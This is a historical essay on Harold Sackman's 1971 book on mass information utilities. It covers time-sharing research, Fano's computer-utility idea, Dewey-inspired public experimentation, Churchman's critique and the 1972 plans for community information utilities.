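# Harold Sackman's "Mass Information Utilities and Social Excellence" (1971) and public computing

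## Harold Sackman and the idea of an information utility

An information utility is a shared computer service that supplies information and computing to many people at a distance, much as a power company supplies electricity. American engineers and social scientists debated the idea through the 1960s and early 1970s, when a computer cost far more than any household could pay and a whole university might share one machine. Harold Sackman, an American psychologist and systems researcher, joined the debate with his book *Mass Information Utilities and Social Excellence* (1971). The word "mass" in the title refers to a utility open to the general public, not only to firms, laboratories or government offices.

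Auerbach, a publisher in Princeton, New Jersey, published the 284-page book, which includes a bibliography and an index. The New York Public Library lists Sackman (1971) as *Mass information and social excellence*, so finding a copy may require searching under both titles. The book is now hard to obtain, and neither its table of contents nor any review from 1971 to 1973 is easy to find. This account therefore rests mostly on what Sackman published around the same time: a 1968 paper on real-time information systems, a conference volume he co-edited in 1970, and summaries of papers he wrote in 1972 and 1973 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. Those works are cited by their own dates below because the views in them may differ from those in the book. In Sackman (1972), *Computers and Social Choice*, he was still writing of a coming era of mass information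 utilities, and he wanted introductory courses at every level of school to prepare people for it.

### From air defense to time-sharing

In the 1960s Sackman worked at the System Development Corporation (SDC), also in Santa Monica. According to the profile *System Development Corporation*, the firm grew out of a RAND laboratory that served the US Air Force and SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defense project at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for which RAND agreed to supply the software. The company's self-published history, *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), includes the heading "SAGE Spawns a Corporation." SAGE operators worked with the computer as events in the air unfolded. Most other computer centers, then and for years afterwards, used batch processing, in which a programmer handed in a job, the staff ran it in a queue, and the results came back hours later.

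Time-sharing removed the queue by letting many people at separate terminals use one computer at once. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, explain how SDC's system did this. A user sat down at a teletype, a keyboard that prints, and told the computer to load a program from disc or magnetic tape. The system copied the program to a magnetic drum, where it waited with other users' programs. Each program in turn moved from the drum into core memory, where the processor could work on it, ran for a fraction of a second, and went back to the drum. If a program had nothing to do because its user was thinking, the system skipped it. The processor ran only one program at a time, but it switched between them so quickly that each user had the illusion of a private machine.

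Time-sharing needed extra hardware and software, and critics doubted that the benefits justified it. They said that the machine wasted its power swapping programs in and out, and that programmers with instant access would grow lazy. Almost nobody had tested either claim, so Sackman and his two co-authors did. They had 12 experienced programmers each debug two programs, one online with normal time-sharing and one offline under a simulated batch system that returned results after two hours. On the harder task, a program for interpreting algebraic equations, debugging took an average of 34.5 hours online and 50.2 offline. On the easier one, a program for finding the only path through a maze, the averages were 4.0 and 12.3 hours. Online debugging used more computer time, with 1,266 seconds against 907 offline for the algebra program and 229 against 191 for the maze.

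The advantage in hours is less certain than the averages make it look. With only 12 participants of very unequal ability, the raw scores showed no statistically significant difference. The difference became significant (at the .025 level) only after the researchers transformed the scores and adjusted for each person's coding skill. The difference in computer time was not significant in either analysis. The hours also included time spent waiting for results, so the two-hour delay increased the offline total, although many real batch systems were slower. A second experiment with nine trainees also found faster debugging online, this time with less computer time. The two studies are decent evidence that interactive access saved people time in debugging. They provide little evidence about the rest of programming, because the experienced group wrote its code offline in both conditions.

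The study became famous for a side result. The slowest programmer needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1 that software engineers have quoted ever since. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reexamined the raw data and found that the ratio mixed people working online with people working offline. Within a single condition, the largest gap was 14 to 1, and it fell to 9.5 to 1 without the three programmers who had used assembly language, a low-level notation, instead of the recommended language. Using data from 61 tasks, Prechelt estimated that the slower half of a group typically takes about twice as long as the faster half.

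Sackman kept comparing time-sharing with batch processing after he moved to RAND, and his later result is more awkward for an advocate of public computing. *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) summarizes an experiment in which the Air Force Academy taught programming to 415 cadets by both methods, on the same computer and in the same language. Problems took equally long to complete with either method, but batch processing needed fewer computer runs. Beginners with well-defined problems found batch easier, while time-sharing suited skilled users with open-ended problems. The cadets still preferred time-sharing. Most customers of a public utility would have been beginners, at least at first, so the finding matters, though perhaps not very much, because these beginners were learning to write programs and a member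 of the public would mainly have used programs written by others.

Sackman continued to insist on testing throughout the rest of his career. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) evaluated Delphi, a popular technique for pooling expert forecasts, against the standards of social experimentation and judged it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted to replace it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments.

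### Why computing looked like electricity

The comparison with public services was about ten years old when Sackman's book appeared. The computer scientist John McCarthy had suggested in 1961 that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system. In January 1965, IEEE Spectrum published an article on "the computer utility approach" by Robert Fano, an MIT engineer. *Some Thoughts About the Social Implications of Accessible Computing*, which Fano wrote with Edward David, argued that the technical means now existed to bring computing within easy reach of everyone in a community. Sprague published a book titled *Information utilities* in 1969.

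Economics did much to make the comparison natural. A large computer was expensive whether or not anyone was using it, and time-sharing let many customers split the bill. They could reach the machine from terminals over ordinary telephone lines, and it could meter their use. The arrangement was roughly that of an electricity company, with a central plant, a line to the premises and a meter. Fano (1967), in *The Computer Utility and the Community*, describes how MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System recorded the processor time and storage that each person used, deducted them from a quota and printed a statement of account on request.

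Government money had paid for the early time-sharing systems. Fano had organized Project MAC, the MIT program behind much of this work, with funds from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. History of Computer Communications, an online history, reports that the grant was $3 million a year and that the agency spent over $12 million on more than a dozen time-sharing projects in 1967.

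Fano's figures show that even the best-known of these systems was far from a mass service. MIT had two identical installations, each built around an IBM 7094 computer, and some 180 terminals in offices, laboratories and a few homes. Each installation could serve up to 30 people at once and still answer small requests within a few seconds, most of the time. When the load grew too heavy, a monitoring program cut the number of users. At that capacity, a city of a million would have needed more than 330 installations for one resident in a hundred to be connected at the same time. Fano still thought that networks of much more powerful machines for the general public were technically possible within the next decade. He worried more about the cost of terminals and communications than the cost of computing. Terminals and communications made up about 20 percent of the cost of running the MIT system,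 but he expected them eventually to cost more than the computing in most cases, which would make them the bigger obstacle for households.

The electricity comparison also leaves out what struck Fano most about his users at MIT, which was that they added to the system, whereas electricity customers only draw current. Users had written more than half of the system's roughly 100 public commands, and an editorial board reviewed new ones much as a journal reviews papers. The average user of the Project MAC machine kept 34 private files and had links to 27 files belonging to other people. Fano compared the result to a library that also held everyone's working papers. He also saw a risk that early design choices could shape a community's intellectual life for a long time, because a system that is good at certain kinds of work attracts more of that work, which steers its development further in that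 direction.

Fano wanted such systems outside the university because he thought modern life had become too complex for unaided minds. People dismiss courses of action because exploring them would take too long. Members of an organization cannot see what their colleagues are doing. Students spend months practicing routine mathematics that a program at MIT already did better than most mathematics majors. Fano suspected that organizations rely on hierarchy mainly because spontaneous coordination would take more information than people can exchange. He concluded that a society with better information could allow more individual freedom and diversity without falling into chaos. His evidence for this conjecture came from researchers on one campus who already had reasons to cooperate. Fano also acknowledged a drawback. How much a system can help one person depends largely on how much information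 it holds about the activities of others, and records of purchases and bank transactions could amount to a description of someone's life.

He thought that good engineering could protect such records better than clerks did, but he did not assume that commercial services would do so, and a private customer would have no way to tell whether they had. He suggested that somebody certify computer systems and inspect them periodically, as happens with bridges and buildings.

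Fano was less sure that a computer utility would resemble other utilities in tending toward monopoly. Power companies tend toward local monopoly because a second set of power lines is wasteful. Computer utilities could use existing telephone lines, so several could compete in one city, and they could interconnect the way banks do when they accept each other's checks. Fano also separated the business into manufacturing, communication, operation and a fourth function similar to publishing, in which independent developers would offer programs through a utility and collect royalties. He left open whether the public would be better served by competition in all four, and remarked that very little thought had gone into the question. The possibility of competition matters for any plan to regulate computer utilities, because the usual argument for supervising a utility's prices is that customers have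 no other supplier.

The 1967 paper closes with the possibility that computers could become the pillars of a "1984" world. Fano was more specific about how in his 1970 essay "Computers in Human Society – For Good or Ill?", which MIT Technology Review's *Community Access* (2008) excerpts. He argued that computers give access to knowledge and knowledge is power, so unless the whole population had access, a "dangerous power gap" would open between those who had computers and those who did not, and above all between organizations and private citizens. "I do not see how individual freedom can survive in such circumstances," he wrote. Wide access would narrow the gap between citizens, but it is less clear that it would do much about the gap between citizens and organizations, because a home terminal does not show its owner what a bank or ministry has on file or how it plans to use that information.

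### The Chicago conference of 1970

Sackman took up these political questions in *The Information Utility and Social Choice* (Sackman and Nie, 1970), a 299-page volume of conference papers he edited with the political scientist Norman Nie. The University of Chicago, Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body for computing associations, jointly sponsored the conference, and AFIPS's press published the volume. Britannica had an obvious interest in the subject because information utilities might replace encyclopedias. The volume drew some notice outside computing. In July 1971, *The Library Quarterly* reviewed it with two other books in a four-page article, *H. Sackman and Norman Nie. The Information Utility and Social Choice* (1971).

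Sackman and Nie divided the papers into three parts. The introduction covers the social prospects of information utilities, their technology and their relation to mass communication. The second part, on "social direction", covers law and regulation (the Federal Communications Commission was then conducting an inquiry into computing and communications), public data banks, international prototypes, and science. The last part, on politics, fills more than a third of the book. Its seven chapters consider how the utility might affect elected representatives, interest groups, opinion polling and the participation of ordinary citizens.

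J. C. R. Licklider, who had directed the Defense Department office that paid for Project MAC, gave the keynote. *Informational Public Utility?* (Hauben, 1998) summarizes it as a choice between two directions for the network. It could encourage people to communicate with one another and to work actively with computers and information, or it could turn them into passive recipients of whatever data it sent out. Licklider's concern goes beyond Fano's power gap between people who have access and people who lack it, because on Licklider's account a country could connect every household and still leave people as passive recipients.

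Edwin Parker's chapter on information utilities and mass communication ends the introduction, so readers met the utility as a possible successor to the press and broadcasting before they met it as a regulated business. Nie returned to mass communication in the political part, linking it to citizen participation in a 32-page chapter, the longest in that part. Dwaine Marvick followed with a shorter chapter on the utility's potential effects on participation. These chapters, which come after Licklider's keynote, are about whether a medium that lets people answer back would bring more of them into politics, a question Fano's engineering paper had hardly touched.

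Harold Borko, another contributor, told his fellow scientists that they were responsible for guiding their inventions in socially desirable directions. He wanted the utility to spread scientific knowledge and improve democratic participation, though others might use it to hoard knowledge or impose totalitarian control. Sackman was blunter and criticized the market. He said that nobody had faced up to the problem of social information on a regulated public utility, and that manufacturers had no guidance about what the public wanted or needed. If immediate profit won by default, he warned, the information utility "could end up as the most barren wasteland of them all." Hauben posted her notes on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, during a dispute over the privatization of parts of the Internet, which she opposed, and she probably chose passages that suited her case. But Sackman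 himself opposed leaving things to the market. In his 1972 RAND paper, he also argued that society, not the marketplace, must shape the new individualism that computer services would bring.

Sackman's later RAND paper, *Planning Information Utilities for Community Excellence*, reviews the conference's insights before turning to community information utilities, the local version that he and his colleagues planned in 1972. The remedy he proposed in Chicago was in keeping with his career. Engineers had advanced computing by designing, testing and revising systems, and he proposed that the public utility develop in the same way, under scientific oversight and with the public interest as the standard.

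## Social excellence through public experiment

Sackman had worked out the philosophy behind this remedy before the Chicago conference. In *A public philosophy for real time information systems*, Sackman (1968) told a computer conference in San Francisco that computing had grown up without a philosophy of its social effects. Ordinary people had been able to ignore the problem because they seldom dealt with a computer directly. Public computer utilities would change that, and he thought that refusing to take a stand on them would amount to choosing to let them develop without direction.

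He also thought that society was changing too fast for its usual ways of solving problems. Solutions that once lasted decades now needed constant revision. Engineers had already faced a similar problem in air defense and spaceflight, where a late answer is worthless. Sackman wanted to bring their solution, the real-time information system, into public life.

### From information to power

Sackman defines a real-time information system as one that continually senses selected changes in its surroundings and responds soon enough to control some of those events while they are still happening. Its performance must also stay above an acceptable minimum, which people check by continual testing. The definition does not mention computers, so a good fire brigade would meet it. In the SAGE air-defense system, radar detected a bomber, operators directed an interceptor toward it, and exercises tested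 how well the whole system worked. If the bomber reached its target, the system had failed to operate in real time, however fast its computers were.

Sackman expected critics to complain that his definition of a real-time system covered almost everything. He replied that it excludes batch processing, studies of the past and plans for the future, because none of them controls events as they occur. By the same test, it would also exclude an information utility that only let people look things up, since reading about a housing shortage, for example, does nothing to relieve it. The utility would become a real-time system only if the public could act through it, which helps explain why voting and polling matter so much to his argument.

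Sackman also traced what he called information power to the link between information and action. Books and films store knowledge separately from action. Radio and television spread it faster, but listeners and viewers still have to act on it themselves. In a real-time system, collected information leads directly to control. An airline clerk who books a seat through a computerized reservation system immediately makes that seat unavailable to every other clerk. Sackman expected such control to follow wherever computers could reach information. He argued that social power in a democracy ultimately comes from the public, so information power is a public trust and whoever holds it must answer to the public.

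Both steps are weaker than he made them sound. Control follows from information in systems that engineers build for control, but a computerized library catalog controls very little. The idea of a public trust also depends on what counts as public. An airline controls its seats, but few people would say it holds its reservation records in trust for the nation. Sackman himself asked where public information ends and private information begins, and who would evaluate the people who evaluate these systems, but he left both questions open.

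### What Sackman took from the pragmatists

Sackman found the main elements of a philosophy for real-time systems in American pragmatism. Charles Peirce, who founded the movement in the 1870s, held that the meaning of a statement lies in its conceivable practical consequences. To say that a bridge is safe, for example, is roughly to predict that it will hold when trucks cross it, and people can test that prediction. William James extended this approach to all of human experience. He also described the world as loosely connected and unfinished, with no single grand design, which Sackman took as support for having many sciences and many experiments.

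Sackman drew most on John Dewey. Dewey believed that science and technology were changing society faster than its institutions could adapt, and he wanted people to rebuild those institutions by experiment. He asked how well a social practice worked and how to improve it, rather than whether the doctrine behind it was true. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey made this a democratic project. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, the book defended participation against skeptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought complex modern societies had room for only a minimal democracy. Sackman quoted a long passage from the book about free inquiry and communication, and asked whether the information utility could be the means of realizing Dewey's dream.

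Sackman's discussion of Dewey also gives the best clue to what "social excellence" means. In Sackman's account, Dewey believed that free access to the available social knowledge would release the public's intelligence and "the excellence of democracy would be enhanced." Elsewhere in the 1968 paper, Sackman usually writes of social effectiveness, meaning how well a society directs events for the benefit of its members. Social excellence therefore probably means the quality of a democracy whose citizens share knowledge fairly and use it to govern themselves well, through procedures they have tested. This is an inference from that paper, but it fits his later warning against letting profit determine what a utility offers, as well as the title of his later RAND paper, *Planning Information Utilities for Community Excellence*.

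Sackman thought he could offer the pragmatists something in return, because they had defended social experiments in principle but had no large examples to point to. He called this "a vulnerable position for one who calls himself a pragmatist." Computers could now collect and analyze data while an experiment was running. Systems engineering could organize the work, because engineers test a system at every stage from its definition to its daily operation. SAGE and the American crewed space program had both been tested this way, each serving as its own laboratory.

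SAGE and Apollo are good evidence that a large organization can test itself as it goes along, but they don't show how a divided public should decide what to test for. Everyone working on SAGE agreed that enemy bombers should be stopped, and everyone at NASA wanted the astronauts to return safely, but members of the public often disagree about the goal.

Dewey had also meant something looser by "experimental." He wanted people to treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them after watching the consequences, and was not thinking mainly of laboratory methods. Sackman wanted more measurement. He knew that logical positivists, who held that statements about values have no scientific meaning, would object, as would most behaviorist psychologists. He replied that people can state a value as a hypothesis, define it by what they would observe, measure it and test it. He argued that keeping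 experiments out of social affairs would leave the best method anyone had found in the hands of a "scientific priesthood."

### Citizens as subjects and experimenters

Sackman thought that in a democracy each citizen had to be both experimenter and subject, roles that most experiments separate, because the public authorizes social changes and then has to live with them. Citizens would have a lifelong responsibility for choosing experiments, judging their results and applying what they learned. He proposed starting with prototype utilities to compare different ways for people to manage social information by computer. Citizens would debate the published results, and improvements would need approval from the public or from an agency it appointed and monitored.

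Sackman acknowledged that this would take more participation than any democracy had ever achieved, including the city-states of ancient Greece. Dewey had expected experts to carry out the inquiries, and asked only that other citizens be able to judge what the findings meant for their common concerns. Dewey's version is more plausible, because someone with a job and children might well read a summary of a trial but is unlikely to help design one trial after another.

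Sackman feared that "a new technological meritocracy" would eclipse the public. He wanted competing experiments, open debate, real choices and public feedback from the design stage onward, so that control would not pass to the old rich or to a new class of technicians. But his plan might itself produce such a class. If running public experiments took a lot of time and training, the people who had both would end up running most of them.

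Sackman looked to education to prevent this. He wanted people to learn throughout their lives, gaining new knowledge as problems arose and in time to deal with them. He developed the idea in a 1972 chapter, "Individualism Old and New," which shares its title with a 1930 book by Dewey. The chapter, which RAND's catalog calls "radically optimistic," imagines an Everyman enriched by lifelong learning and free to make a wider range of moral and intellectual choices.

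In *Computers and Human Problems*, Sackman (1973) was much gloomier about the computer profession. The public had spent $100 billion on computing advances within one generation and had little humane use to show for it. Vendors had a "gentleman's agreement" to hold down software costs by leaving out user training, testing and evaluation, and university computer scientists had gained respectability by ignoring people and social problems. He still thought that social experiments with a community information utility held great promise, but the people best equipped to run them were the computer professionals he was criticizing, who had so far shown little interest.

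Voting would be the most direct way for citizens to act through the utility. Sackman suggested more frequent votes, and electronic polls on important issues as they came up, so that the public could supervise elected officials more closely. Gibson recounts in *Can We Salvage Digital Democracy* that better polling was among the first democratic uses that computer scientists and social scientists saw for computers.

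Sackman was cautious about polling because he feared that a fickle public could control its officials too tightly and create a more virulent form of what Alexis de Tocqueville had called the tyranny of the majority. More power for the public also meant more work and responsibility, including keeping a fair balance between changing majorities and many different minorities. Dewey's ideas suggest a further problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the important thing about a majority was how it formed. A poll taken within hours of an event would mostly record what people thought before they had discussed it.

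### A worked example

A made-up case can illustrate both the appeal of Sackman's method and its main difficulty. A town of 10,000 people tries out a new bus timetable. It saves 6,000 people 2 minutes a day each, adds 30 minutes a day to the journeys of another 1,000, and doesn't affect the remaining 3,000. At the end of the trial the town holds an electronic vote. The unaffected people don't vote, and the new timetable wins by 6,000 to 1,000. But the timetable saves a total of 12,000 minutes a day and adds 30,000, so the town loses 18,000 minutes a day overall.

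Suppose the hypothesis was "the new timetable is better for the town." The trial confirms it if the town counts the people who gain and lose time, but refutes it if the town adds up the minutes, because the median resident gains 2 minutes while the average resident loses 1.8. Both results come from correct calculations on the same data.

The trial was still worth running, because without it the town might never have learned that 1,000 people would lose half an hour a day. But the town could not decide which measure to use by collecting more data of the same kind. Even the total in minutes contains a value judgment, since it treats one person losing 30 minutes as equal to 15 people losing 2 minutes each. A transport engineer has no special authority on whether those losses are equal. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Computers and Society in the Past Half Century*, quotes a similar point from his own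 1976 book, that judging an organization's goals involves human values and takes wisdom as well as expert testimony.

Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Dewey, that testing means is useless until somebody has settled the ends. According to *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that people do not settle their ends before looking for means, because learning what they must do or give up to reach an end changes how much they want it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man buying a suit. He usually cares more about price and durability than about style, but this suit is for job interviews, so he may decide to give style more weight. He could not simply apply his old priorities and had to work out the right weights for this purchase.

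The town could do much the same. It might start by counting votes, then discover that many of the 1,000 losers are hospital workers who now miss their last connection home. It might then decide that no timetable should cost anyone more than 10 minutes a day, and test a third timetable against that rule. Dewey and his co-author James Tufts wanted this kind of standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought a criterion should be definite enough to use and flexible enough for later experience to change how people interpret it.

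The town has changed its measure because of what it learned from the trial, which is a good reason to think that evidence can bear on values. People still have to choose a measure. Dewey accepted that deliberation always relies on something people value and are not questioning at the time, though they may question it later.

The answer is less satisfactory for a town than for the man buying a suit, who decides how much each consideration counts and bears the consequences of his own mistakes. In the town, the 6,000 people who gain from the new timetable would also be the majority in any vote on changing the measure, and they might see no reason to change it. Dewey did not think such a vote would settle the moral question. He treated the claims people make on one another as a separate source of moral evidence, which the general good does not automatically override. But recognizing the claim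 of the 1,000 will not get them home sooner unless somebody has the power to act on it.

Sackman's checks and balances were meant to provide that power. But he expected to discover the right ones through a long course of social experiments, and minorities would need protection during them. Besides revising its measures publicly, the town would therefore need safeguards in place before the first trial, such as a limit on individual losses or a right of appeal, that a majority could not vote away halfway through.

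### Churchman's questions

C. West Churchman, a philosopher and systems theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that public information systems had such an obvious purpose. In *Real Time Systems and Public Information*, a paper for the same San Francisco conference, Churchman (1968) asked whether it was feasible to build systems that would inform the public about social policy more quickly and accurately, and whether it was desirable. He asked the same questions about systems that would report public opinion to legislators and the executive. He thought none of the four questions had an easy answer.

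Churchman's doubt about feasibility was partly a doubt about demand. He said that newspapers such as the *New York Times*, along with radio and television, already did a reasonably good job of informing people but were not widely used, and he asked why easier access should change that. Cook (1989) later argued in *The Informed Citizen* that the main obstacle to informed citizenship in rich democracies is how people direct their attention, not a shortage of information. Mowshowitz believes the Internet has brought neither greater enlightenment nor more democratic government. He offers little argument for this sweeping claim, but it describes the sort of outcome one would expect if Churchman's doubt about demand were justified.

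People will probably look up information that affects them directly. The 1,000 bus riders who lose half an hour a day have a strong reason to study the results of the trial, but the 6,000 who gain 2 minutes have little reason to, even though they are the ones who would have to change their votes. Easier access would help the town mainly if it also showed the losses to people who were not looking for them.

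Churchman compared two views of information to judge whether a better-informed public was desirable. In the first, which is close to Sackman's position, citizens have goals, government tries to reconcile them fairly, and information removes ignorance on both sides. The answer to all four of Churchman's questions is then yes, provided that a vast educational program teaches people to value information.

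In Churchman's second view, no information about social policy is objective. People use it to get others to act as they want, and it loses some of its force each time they use it. In his example from the Vietnam War, one speaker tells Americans that the North Vietnamese massacred 60,000 Catholics, while another says that American bombing killed as many North Vietnamese civilians. Each is trying to produce a reaction for or against the war. Even a true statement can mislead, because the speaker has to choose which facts to include and what context to present them in. A powerful public information system would then be a tool for whichever group designed it. On this view, a single system would end in civil war or fascism, so there should at least be several competing ones.

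Churchman thought both views too simple, but he sided with the second. He found the first somewhat dishonest, because people who insist on objective information can avoid stating their own moral commitments. The prediction of civil war or fascism is hard to take literally, and he gave little support for it. His point about selection is much stronger, and the bus trial supports it. A town official could truthfully report that six times as many people gained as lost without mentioning how many minutes they gained or lost.

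Churchman believed that some goals are morally legitimate and others are not, and that valid information directs people toward the legitimate ones. He therefore did not conclude that information can mean whatever anyone wants. His standard is hard to apply while people disagree about which goals are legitimate, and he offered no authority to settle the matter because he held that nobody could claim to be an expert on morality. He thought that people learn morality by living, and perhaps by experimenting, with everyone acting as both subject and observer.

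That is nearly Sackman's description of the citizen, but the two men drew different conclusions from it. Sackman expected the public to work out its values during the experiments, while Churchman wanted designers to make an explicit moral commitment before they built anything. The planners in the bus town would have to say in advance whether they would judge the timetable by votes, total minutes or the largest individual loss, and defend their choice. Churchman thought system scientists habitually avoided this commitment by saying that moral questions were for managers or the public to decide. He considered that answer childish and expected his advice to be ignored.

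## Access, ownership and planning in the proposed utility

Churchman had wanted designers to commit themselves before they built anything. When Sackman and others drew up plans for a community information utility (CIU), they committed themselves on access but could not agree on who should own the utility or look after the public's files.

The plan took shape at about the time Sackman's book appeared, so the two are easy to confuse. According to Hauben, Sackman had spoken in Chicago in 1970 of global information utilities and growing international cooperation. The CIU was to start much smaller, with a prototype in one community. dblp's *AFIPS Fall Joint Computing Conference 1971* lists a session on planning CIUs in Las Vegas in November 1971, at which Barry Boehm of RAND presented "Conference results," so the planning conference had probably met by then. Sackman and Boehm (1972) published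 the proceedings as a 501-page volume, *Planning community information utilities*, and RAND issued several chapters separately. These papers don't show what the 1971 book contained.

Parker, Boehm and Sackman (1972) report in *Community Information Utilities* that the participants discussed which services a prototype should offer, how to provide them at a reasonable cost, and how best to organize and finance them. The services came first because the rest of the design depended on them. *System Design for Community Information Utilities*, another of the RAND papers, also begins with what the services would require of the system.

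### Terminals and connections

Farquhar (1972), in *Education and Library Services for Community Information Utilities*, pictured a home whose residents could connect to a source of television programs, a computer, or an organization such as the library, one at a time or all at once. The conference participants agreed that anyone who wanted a terminal should get one free.

A free terminal would have removed only part of the cost that had worried Fano. The proceedings include a 44-page chapter on the connections, *Computer-Communications for the Community Information Utility* (Baran, 1972). Paul Baran, an engineer, had been writing about the problem since his time at RAND in the 1960s. According to *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (Baran, 1968), communications made up more than half the system cost in some of the computer utilities then under consideration. As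 a made-up example, suppose serving one household costs $30 a month, with $16 for communications, $8 for computing and $6 for the terminal. A household with a free terminal would still pay $24, or 80 percent of the total.

Communications cost so much partly because engineers had designed the telephone system for conversation. Someone at a terminal types a line, reads the answer and thinks, but an ordinary call ties up the line throughout. If each user sends or receives data 5 percent of the time, each user's separate line sits idle for the other 95 percent. A device could combine many users' bursts of data on one shared line. Federal rules allowed a single company to do this for its own staff but prevented separate customers from banding together to do it. Baran had pointed out in *The Coming Computer Utility* in 1967 that the rules therefore favored large companies. They would have put neighbors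 sharing a community system at a disadvantage. Baran also hoped that radio or microwave links would make data transmission much cheaper.

### Services, software and data banks

Farquhar was most ambitious about education. He thought the CIU could supplement the schools, become the center of a completely restructured system, or provide all education by itself. Children would get lessons suited to their needs, and adults could study for work or pleasure. School buildings would be less crowded, and the home would again become the center of young people's lives. He acknowledged that some "technical isolation" might result. These were large claims for a system nobody had built. Supplementing the schools is much more believable than replacing them completely, because children would still have a teacher if the system broke down. In his 1972 review, Sackman noted that educational researchers were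 moving away from computer-aided instruction and toward making sources of knowledge more accessible to students, which seems closer to the work of a library than to automated schooling.

Local government was another possible customer. Edward Blum of the New York City-Rand Institute wrote a separate paper on this, *The community information utility and municipal services* (1972). A RAND study, Yin's *Cable Television* (1973), considered public safety, health care, social services and other municipal uses of cable, and concluded that, with a few exceptions, cable was unlikely to save money or improve services dramatically. It could improve only the communication part of a service. Yin was writing about cable and not the whole CIU, but the same limit would apply to much of what a terminal could do. For example, a resident could report a broken streetlight from home, but the city would still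 have to send someone to repair it.

The software designers had to support all these services on one system. In *Software for the Community Information Utility*, Cohen (1972) examined what messages each service would exchange with users, how it would organize and maintain its files, how it depended on other services, how much of the workload it would create, and how much security and privacy it needed. A library catalog and a clinic's patient records might need similar search programs but very different protection.

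Cohen concluded that designers did not yet know enough about scheduling under heavy workloads or about how the organization of programs affected response time and availability. In the simplest standard queueing model of a time-shared computer, the average response time is the time a request would take on an idle machine divided by the fraction of the machine's capacity that is free. A request that needs half a second takes 1 second on average when the machine is half busy, 5 seconds when it is 90 percent busy and 10 seconds when it is 95 percent busy. A small rise in demand on election night could therefore make a heavily loaded but tolerable system very slow.

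Designers also needed better ways to measure performance and to use the measurements to make specific improvements. A technician who knows that responses average 10 seconds still does not know whether to buy a faster processor, reorganize the files or change the order in which the machine takes requests. The size of the data banks was also unknown, and was only partly a technical question because it depended on which public records went into them.

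Cohen recommended analyzing each service thoroughly, then running simulations and pilot applications. This was much the same approach as Sackman's, applied to software. The simulations would have mattered as much as the pilots, since a pilot with a few hundred users might never produce the loads that worried Cohen.

### The agreements and the missing owner

The participants agreed that the CIU was a true public utility but should first be tried in a community prototype. They also agreed that everyone had a basic right to know and was entitled to access to public information. The utility was to offer the optional free terminal, serve all levels of society, and not be limited narrowly to geographical communities. Parker and colleagues report that the participants disagreed about who owned the CIU, whether terminals should be standardized, and who should manage files of public information.

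The principles depend on how these disagreements are settled. For example, somebody has to buy the free terminals. A city could use taxes, while a company would have to recover the money from subscribers or advertisers and might supply a terminal that worked only with its own services. A common standard would prevent that and probably make terminals cheaper, but it might tie everyone to the equipment of 1972. Baran's 1967 paper suggests a middle course. He wanted free exchange across systems, which requires a common message format but not necessarily identical terminals.

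The right to know has a similar gap. Suppose a tenant wants to see the safety inspections of her building. The housing department wrote the reports, the utility stores them, and a private firm supplied the search program. If a report is missing or wrong, she needs to know which of the three must produce or correct it. She cannot enforce her right until one of them has that duty. Whoever manages the files may also decide which ones count as public.

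Clarke (1969), in *The Concept of a Community Information System*, had suggested one answer for a narrower system that would measure the quality of public services. Its operator should be separate from the service it measured, with the power to obtain the data and the technical competence to make them useful. A housing department, for example, could not then hide its own bad inspections. Clarke acknowledged that such a system might misuse confidential information, encourage hasty conclusions or stifle worthwhile innovation, but thought the community's need for better judgments outweighed these risks. The separation seems right, although an operator powerful enough to demand records from every department would itself need supervision.

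As a public utility, the CIU could have been owned by a city or by investors, since Americans already bought electricity from both kinds of company. The choice mattered for service to all levels of society. A city council cannot tax people outside its boundaries and has no obligation to serve them. A company can serve people in both places, but it has little reason to connect anyone who costs more to serve than they pay unless a regulator requires it. Ownership would also affect the prototype, since an owner who hoped to expand would benefit from declaring the trial a success.

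Sackman could have replied that ownership was a good subject for an experiment. One town might try a municipal utility and another a regulated company, and residents could compare the two. This would be useful, but before its trial began, each town would still need an owner, a file manager, and an agreement about what would happen to the equipment and records if the trial failed.

Competition was another option. Fano had pointed out that several utilities could operate over the same telephone lines, so no single owner would control access. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, later published *Arguments for a moratorium on the construction of a community information utility*, which urged a prudent and decentralized approach. Competing companies would probably have dealt with the terminal question faster than a committee. But they would have had no obvious reason to give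 terminals to people with little money to spend, and the housing department would still have been the only source of its inspection reports.

### Planning with the public

Sackman wanted residents to use the CIU for planning as well as information. He argued for this in the introduction to a 1972 book, *Computers and the Problems of Society*, which RAND reissued as a paper in 1973. Sackman wrote that people were increasingly dissatisfied with planning at all levels and were demanding a more democratic kind. He thought a real-time CIU could provide it through social experiments with continuous testing and evaluation.

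A city that wanted to change its clinics' opening hours, for instance, would ordinarily commission a study, hold a hearing and adopt a plan that might last for years. With a CIU, it could publish current waiting times, collect proposals from residents at home, try one for a month and show everyone the results before deciding whether to keep it. Planning would become a series of small, reversible decisions in which citizens took part.

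This would be an improvement on a hearing that 20 people attend on a weekday afternoon. But the city would hear mostly from people who used their terminals, and free terminals would not help patients who could not or would not use them. Continuous testing would also require continuous record-keeping, and a log of who asked about which clinic could reveal who was ill. The dispute over public files would therefore soon extend to personal records.

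In his 1972 review, Sackman urged the computer world to vigorously pursue professional certification, user safeguards and public utility regulation as part of its obligation to society. Certification would apply to the people who built and ran the systems, and regulation to the company or agency they worked for. Regulating the employer matters because a qualified programmer can still carry out an employer's bad policy. Baran had already called for professional licensing to help protect privacy.

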